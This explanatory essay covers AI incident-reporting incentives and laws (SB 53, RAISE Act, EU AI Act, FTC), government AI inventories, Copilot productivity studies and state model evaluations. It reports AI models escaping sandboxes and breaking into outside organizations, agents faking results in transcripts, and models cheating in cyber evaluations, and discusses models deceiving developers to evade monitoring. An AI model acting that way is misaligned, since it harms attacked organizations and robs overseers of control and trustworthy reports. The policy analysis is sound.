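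The argument also fails if some companies never looked for incidents. Imagine 100 companies, of which 50 searched their logs. Ten found a serious incident and kept quiet, and the other 40 published clean results. If the 50 that never searched had incidents at the same rate, 10 of them also had one. Sixty companies are now silent and 20 of them had an incident, so customers should put the chance that any silent company had one at one in three. Disclosing an incident would raise that chance to certainty, so a company that found one looks better if it stays silent.

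In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. It warned that the others' silence didn't prove they had avoided such incidents. Within about two months, journalists had prompted Meta and Google to confirm break-ins by their own models. Until then, both had looked the same as a company with nothing to report.

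### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the program. NASA has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

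A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a strip that has the sender's name on it. NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the strip as proof that the sender filed a report. They can also warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards. The FAA is not allowed to use these reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime.

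A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in some other way. This immunity applies only if the violation was unintentional and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, so pilots still have reason to be careful.

If a pilot faces a 60-day suspension and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for staying silent is three days of suspension. Reporting has almost no downside and protects the pilot if the FAA finds out, so the pilot has a reason to report even when the chance of getting caught is tiny.

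The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million. But the reports cannot be used to measure how often anything happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Even without duplicates, the number of reports is only a minimum for the number of events. If pilots report 25% of 200 dangerous approaches in one year and 50% of 150 the next, the number of reports rises from 50 to 75 while the number of dangerous approaches falls by a quarter.

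An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could take reports from engineers. Engineers would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots, since thousands of pilots fly similar routes but perhaps only a dozen people know about a particular AI test. The system's administrators might have to withhold details or publish them much later.

### Companies that report their own pollution

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. To get the full benefit, a company must discover the violation through a regular audit or similar system, report it within 21 days and fix it, usually within 60 days. The EPA can then waive the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. It may still collect any money the company saved through the violation, so breaking the rules and then reporting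 it isn't profitable.

Short and Toffel studied this program in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity for the violations they reported. Both findings fit Kaplow and Shavell's condition, since enforcement raises the penalty facilities expect for staying silent and immunity lowers the penalty for reporting.

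*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also scrutinized them less afterwards, which is a further reward for reporting. The self-reporting program may not have caused the improvement, because companies that volunteered may already have been planning to clean up.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported were typically minor, often failures to file paperwork. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have withheld the serious ones because reporting them was more expensive. An AI regulator that received many trivial reports would face the same question.

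### Paying employees to report

Employees can make it much more likely that a hidden incident comes out. Suppose 30 employees know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of telling the government. If they decide independently, there is a 45% chance that at least one will tell. Doubling each employee's chance to 4% raises that to 71%. If the penalty for concealment is $10 million, the average penalty for hiding the incident rises from about $4.5 million to $7.1 million.

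Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) tested whether such rewards matter by studying frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Rewards are often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Health care may differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

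The study also shows why people might need a reward. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important responsibilities.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, would not qualify. Even if California paid similar awards, an employee could get at most $300,000 for one violation, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. But if a company misled investors about an incident, an employee who told the SEC might be eligible for a much larger award.

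SB 53 doesn't pay employees for reporting, but it bans retaliation against those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

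These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed the group. An engineer who happens to find an incident while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

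### What California requires

According to the text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An incident is critical if it falls into one of four categories:

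- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

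Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarized the reporting duty as covering deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion, but omitted deception.

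SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED says this exception covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena argue that it probably doesn't, because the test was designed to bring out hacking skills, not attempts to deceive OpenAI. The wording supports their reading. They wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. Investigators later found faked results in some transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. It is still hard to show that the attack demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

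A company should not have to determine whether an incident shows a greater risk before reporting it. Arnold and Llerena point out that governments collect reports partly to find this out. A report under SB 53 needs to include only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

The duty also covers only "frontier models", those trained with more compute than the law's threshold, so Anthropic would not have to report incidents involving most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but F is zero for them because the law's penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

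SB 53 makes reporting incidents less risky for companies by exempting the reports from the state's public records law, although officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. But it does little to help the state catch companies that fail to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

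SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban makes it riskier for a company to offer false reassurance, but the company can comply by saying less.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The group could make that accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating. Outsiders have no comparable way to spot an incident that a company never reported. In August, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

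California has to publish yearly totals of incident reports, without company names, starting in January 2027. Like the aviation counts, these totals will not show how often incidents happen. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that companies did not report incidents.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its sponsors originally wanted much higher penalties, and the difference matters a great deal under Kaplow and Shavell's condition. The last column shows the expected fine for not reporting an incident, assuming a 20% chance of getting caught and the maximum penalty.

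| Rule | Deadline | Maximum fine | Average cost of silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York's 2025 bill | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $2 million, then $6 million |
| New York's final law | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $120 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion |

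The fines in the 2025 bill come from Willkie (2025), a law firm, and those in the final law from IRMI, an insurance publisher.

New York's governor wanted to copy California's 15-day reporting deadline and require reports only when an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Under the final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. A company therefore can't postpone its report just by not reaching a conclusion.

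But New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not count there either. Illinois uses the same definition. New York will publish its first incident totals in 2028. An earlier draft of New York's law would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, Whistleblower Network News reported. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's law protects whistleblowers but New York's does not.

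The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice that accompanies the law sets deadlines for the first report: two days for major disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Companies must then send updates and a final report.

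The European rules mention cybersecurity breaches, so they fit the 2026 break-ins better than California's four categories do. They also cover more models, because their compute threshold is lower. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta still has to follow the law itself, but it has not accepted the code's specific deadlines.

On paper, the EU has by far the largest penalties for AI developers that don't report incidents. Its AI Office can also demand documents and test models, which should make it more likely to catch them. But it has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026, and a high maximum fine does little to deter companies that expect regulators never to impose it. The law may also be less effective for models that companies use only internally, because its duties mainly cover models on the European market.

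### The FTC's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices without an AI-specific law. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

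The investigation makes hidden incidents more likely to come out because companies have to answer its questions. It does less to raise the penalty, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. The FTC usually gets an order against the company and can impose fines if the company violates that order.

The investigation could also discourage voluntary disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the public more about their incidents than Meta or Google had, and were the first companies known to have received the FTC's demands for documents. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI and Anthropic may instead have attracted attention because their incidents were among the most serious. The FTC could reduce the problem by asking every large developer the same questions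 and treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

### Industry's objections

Companies have complained for years that AI safety laws cover too much. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, notes that Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill over concerns that it was "too broadly written". Broad reporting duties can overwhelm officials with minor incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But a threshold that excludes the Hugging Face attack is probably too high.

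Short deadlines can also take staff away from stopping an attack, and first accounts are often wrong, as OpenAI's was in July. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a brief notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident. California and New York already let companies amend their reports.

Different rules in each state add costs too. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the 72-hour deadline creates another state standard. Both states can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Until it does, a company can avoid much of the complexity by meeting the strictest deadline everywhere.

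The industry reasonably worries that incident reports could expose trade secrets and security flaws, but this is mainly a reason to keep the full reports confidential. Arnold and Llerena think some state laws already take confidentiality too far by restricting what officials can share with other governments. Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit some information in anonymous or combined form, so that a company isn't punished for finding a problem first.

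*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed California's AI safety law but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack. The company may have changed its mind about the risks. It also has a commercial reason to support a stronger reporting rule, because it has already suffered the consequences of disclosure and the rule would make its competitors disclose their incidents too.

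## Governments' claims about their own AI

Governments that tell AI companies what to report also publish their own claims about AI. American agencies list the AI systems they use, the British government has announced how much time AI saves its staff, and both countries test companies' models and publish the results. Laws like SB 53 don't apply to these claims, so any checking is up to auditors, other departments and outsiders.

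### Lists of AI systems

A 2020 executive order requires US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, except for classified uses and research projects. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, checked an early round of these lists, covering 23 civilian agencies. Three agencies said they had no uses of AI, and the other 20 listed 1,241 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 lists gave full information for every entry, and the other 15 had gaps or errors.

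GAO compared each agency's list of AI systems with the official instructions, ran electronic tests for missing data, outliers and duplicates, and read officials' written answers about the data. In 346 entries, the agency had not said whether the system was in use or only planned. In another 151, the agency gave an answer that was not one of the choices, such as "FDA approved". Nine agencies had listed 277 research projects they should have left out. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

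Officials blamed the errors on staff mistakes, different readings of the instructions, and other causes. This is believable because many of the errors made the lists longer but brought the agencies little benefit.

These tests could not find AI systems that an agency had never listed. To look for omissions, auditors could compare the list with a separate record, such as the agency's software contracts. If they picked 50 AI systems at random from the contracts and 10 were not on the list, the agency had probably left out about a fifth of the systems it bought. This check would not find unlisted systems that the agency's staff had built.

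By April 2026 the combined list had grown to 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of them. When FedScoop asked whether the growth came from better reporting or from new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution answered, "It's probably both and also NASA". NASA's list had grown especially fast. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, but it took the numbers from the agencies' own lists, so it can't separate new uses from better reporting either.

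The total also depends on what counts as an entry. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies file a yearly certificate for many off-the-shelf commercial products instead of listing each use, unless the use is "high-impact". An AI office assistant with thousands of users may therefore not be counted, while a small experiment counts as one entry.

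The Justice Department says its list of AI uses is incomplete because it withheld some information under existing laws and policies, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Agencies' lists can also change after publication. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its 2025 list in February 2026, but the spreadsheet on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) dates from May, after the government had published the combined total.

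Since 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. The record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register of these records had only 33 entries in January 2025. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a 2024 report and found that 37% of them, about 32, were already using AI. Some of that AI was probably exempt from the requirement, so these figures don't show how many records were missing.

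### Twenty-six minutes a day

In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organizations. Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

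The UK government had reason to welcome a high estimate of the time Copilot saved. *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reports that the government wanted to save £45 billion a year through higher productivity, with AI at the center of the plan. The Government Digital Service ran the Copilot trial as part of an initiative to increase the use of AI, so it was testing a policy it was also promoting. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the trial as evidence of significant productivity gains.

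The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff chose a range for how much time Copilot saved them each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts then averaged the midpoints of the ranges staff chose, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

Only 7,115 people answered the survey, about 36% of those with licenses, and they seem to have been more active users than the rest. Of those who answered, 2% had never used Copilot, while about 20% of all license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, according to Microsoft's data. If those 20% saved no time and the other license holders saved as much as the users who answered the survey, the average would fall to about 21 minutes.

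A more serious problem is that staff had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot, and such guesses can be wrong even about whether AI saves time. In a randomized experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The experiment tested AI tools from early 2025 on a different kind of work, so it doesn't show that Copilot slowed civil servants down.

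### A smaller trial with a stopwatch

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, also studied the use of its own 1,000 licenses. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

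Unlike the national survey, the evaluation counted time as lost if people did not use what Copilot produced or did a task only because they had Copilot. For example, spending half an hour on an image that would have taken two hours by hand appears to save an hour and a half, but it counts as a loss of half an hour if the person would not otherwise have made the image. These corrections cut the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. They may be too harsh, since some of the extra work could have been worth doing.

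Even so, multiplying the corrected savings by the number of tasks in the diaries gives roughly 25 minutes per person per working day, almost the same as the national figure. The match is weak confirmation, because both figures come from users' guesses.

The department therefore also timed 11 people doing set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot then scored the results.

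| Task | Average saving in diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizing reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Excel data analysis | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 and 4.0 |

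In the timed tasks, Copilot did very well at summarizing reports, but Excel users were slower and less accurate with it. In the diaries, people had reported large time savings on data analysis. They had also reported saving about 12 minutes on each email, but the timed saving was 13 seconds. With only 11 people, some of these differences may reflect who happened to be good at Excel. The set tasks were also probably shorter than much of the work in the diaries.

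The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it, though the evaluators asked only six of them. Productivity was not a key aim of the study, so Copilot may still have had an effect, but the government was announcing productivity gains it had not yet established. Saving time doesn't always raise productivity, because people don't always spend the saved time on more work. Some staff told the evaluators that they used it for strategic tasks, and others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

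The department could have measured productivity better with the licenses it had. It gave about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff, and it could have randomly chosen a second group to go without and compared how much work the two groups completed. This comparison would be difficult for policy advisers, whose output is hard to count, but easier for staff who process applications or answer letters.

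### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign AI models. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

Both sets of scores may be accurate, because they come from different benchmarks. DeepSeek's results put V4 about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI also found the two about level in science and mathematics. On one mathematics test, V4 scored 97% and Opus 92%. But V4 scored lower than Opus on rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 60%) and on hacking challenges (32% against 46%).

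CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converted the results to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

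The size of the gap depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, which is reasonable, but counting only science and mathematics would have put V4 much closer to the American models. To avoid favoring one side, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it was running the model properly.

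These precautions matter because the Commerce Department has an interest in the outcome. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found that its models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The commerce secretary called relying on such models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). But in 2026 CAISI also published a result that favored DeepSeek, finding that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

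DeepSeek released V4's weights, so anyone with enough chips can rerun the public benchmarks CAISI used, but outsiders can't repeat the software-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. When CAISI published the evaluation, it had not yet released a detailed description of that test or of its statistical method. CAISI's results can also be hard to compare over time. CAISI (2025) used more questions to measure Chinese censorship than CAISI's first report did, and warned that the scores were not directly comparable.

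Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a partial check on CAISI's results. It found that V4 and another open Chinese model were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. This also suggests a longer lag than DeepSeek's own results did, but hacking is only one of the five subjects CAISI tested. The two institutes are not fully independent of each other. CAISI ran some of its tests with Inspect, software that AISI developed, and the institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together. A bug in Inspect could affect both institutes' results, though outsiders can look for bugs because the code is public.

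### The British test with a setup error

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The models had to find their own way in, because AISI had not planted one. AISI disclosed with the results that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it intended.

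*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate under those conditions was at least 78%, at 95% confidence. But if the setup error affected every run, more runs would not correct it, just as more seismic readings could not correct the error from applying the Nevada formula to Soviet tests.

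AISI can still conclude that the newer models are better at hacking, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access. To learn whether they would have broken in without that access, AISI would have to fix the error and rerun the test. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the test did not show what an ordinary customer could do to a well-defended company.

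The security firm Irregular, whose tests led to several of the 2026 break-ins, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category. Irregular used different tasks, so its results support the claim of rapid progress but don't confirm the result on AISI's network.

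### Who checks the state evaluator

To repeat AISI's test, an outsider would need the simulated network from AISI and a model without safeguards from OpenAI. AISI therefore depends on OpenAI's cooperation, much as METR depends on companies for access. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to test V4.

National auditors can examine how CAISI and AISI spend their money, but repeating an AI test would be far from their usual work. The public has to rely on AISI to report most of its own mistakes, which it has been unusually willing to do. It disclosed the setup error and its agents' attacks on real organizations, and in July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons AISI drew from the attacks and called it "a good group", according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation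 of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Schneier was commenting on AISI's report about itself, and AISI could report only the problems it had noticed.

AISI could get a better check by giving CAISI written instructions for building the network and having CAISI's staff run the test separately. CAISI's staff might avoid a setup error that both institutes would miss in a joint test, and a large difference between the two sets of results would show that something had gone wrong. This would work like the second measurements in Gujarat. It might not persuade China, though, because the American and British governments are close allies.

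### Weapons that governments review in secret

Public lists of government AI leave out most military systems. GAO excluded the US Defense Department from its 2023 review because it had already examined the department separately. OMB exempts the department and the intelligence agencies from certifying their off-the-shelf AI. Britain's register also has exemptions for national security.

Governments check new weapons but rarely publish the results. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, but not to publish their answer. The United States never ratified the protocol but carries out similar reviews, and a Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Publishing every detail would help an enemy defeat the weapons,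 but if a government says a weapon passed its review, outsiders can't tell what tests it faced or whether any weapon has ever failed.

More than 50 countries have endorsed a declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for legal reviews, careful testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspections, so each country judges its own compliance.

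On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text. The Science Diplomat reported that governments had not decided whether the text would be legally binding. There is also no agreement on how to verify compliance.

Verification would be harder than it was under New START, because inspectors can't tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting, which its owner could change after the inspectors left. Attestation could show which program a drone was running on the day of the inspection, but few armies would let a rival study that program or monitor it in wartime.

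In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed using records of attacks to check that a human had decided on each one. A country would keep evidence of each decision and give an international body a cryptographic hash of the record. If an attack later looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the record and use the hash to check that it hadn't been altered. An unaltered record could still be misleading, since an operator might have approved the strike without looking at the target. A country could also leave an attack unrecorded, and inspectors would then need witnesses or wreckage to find out about it.
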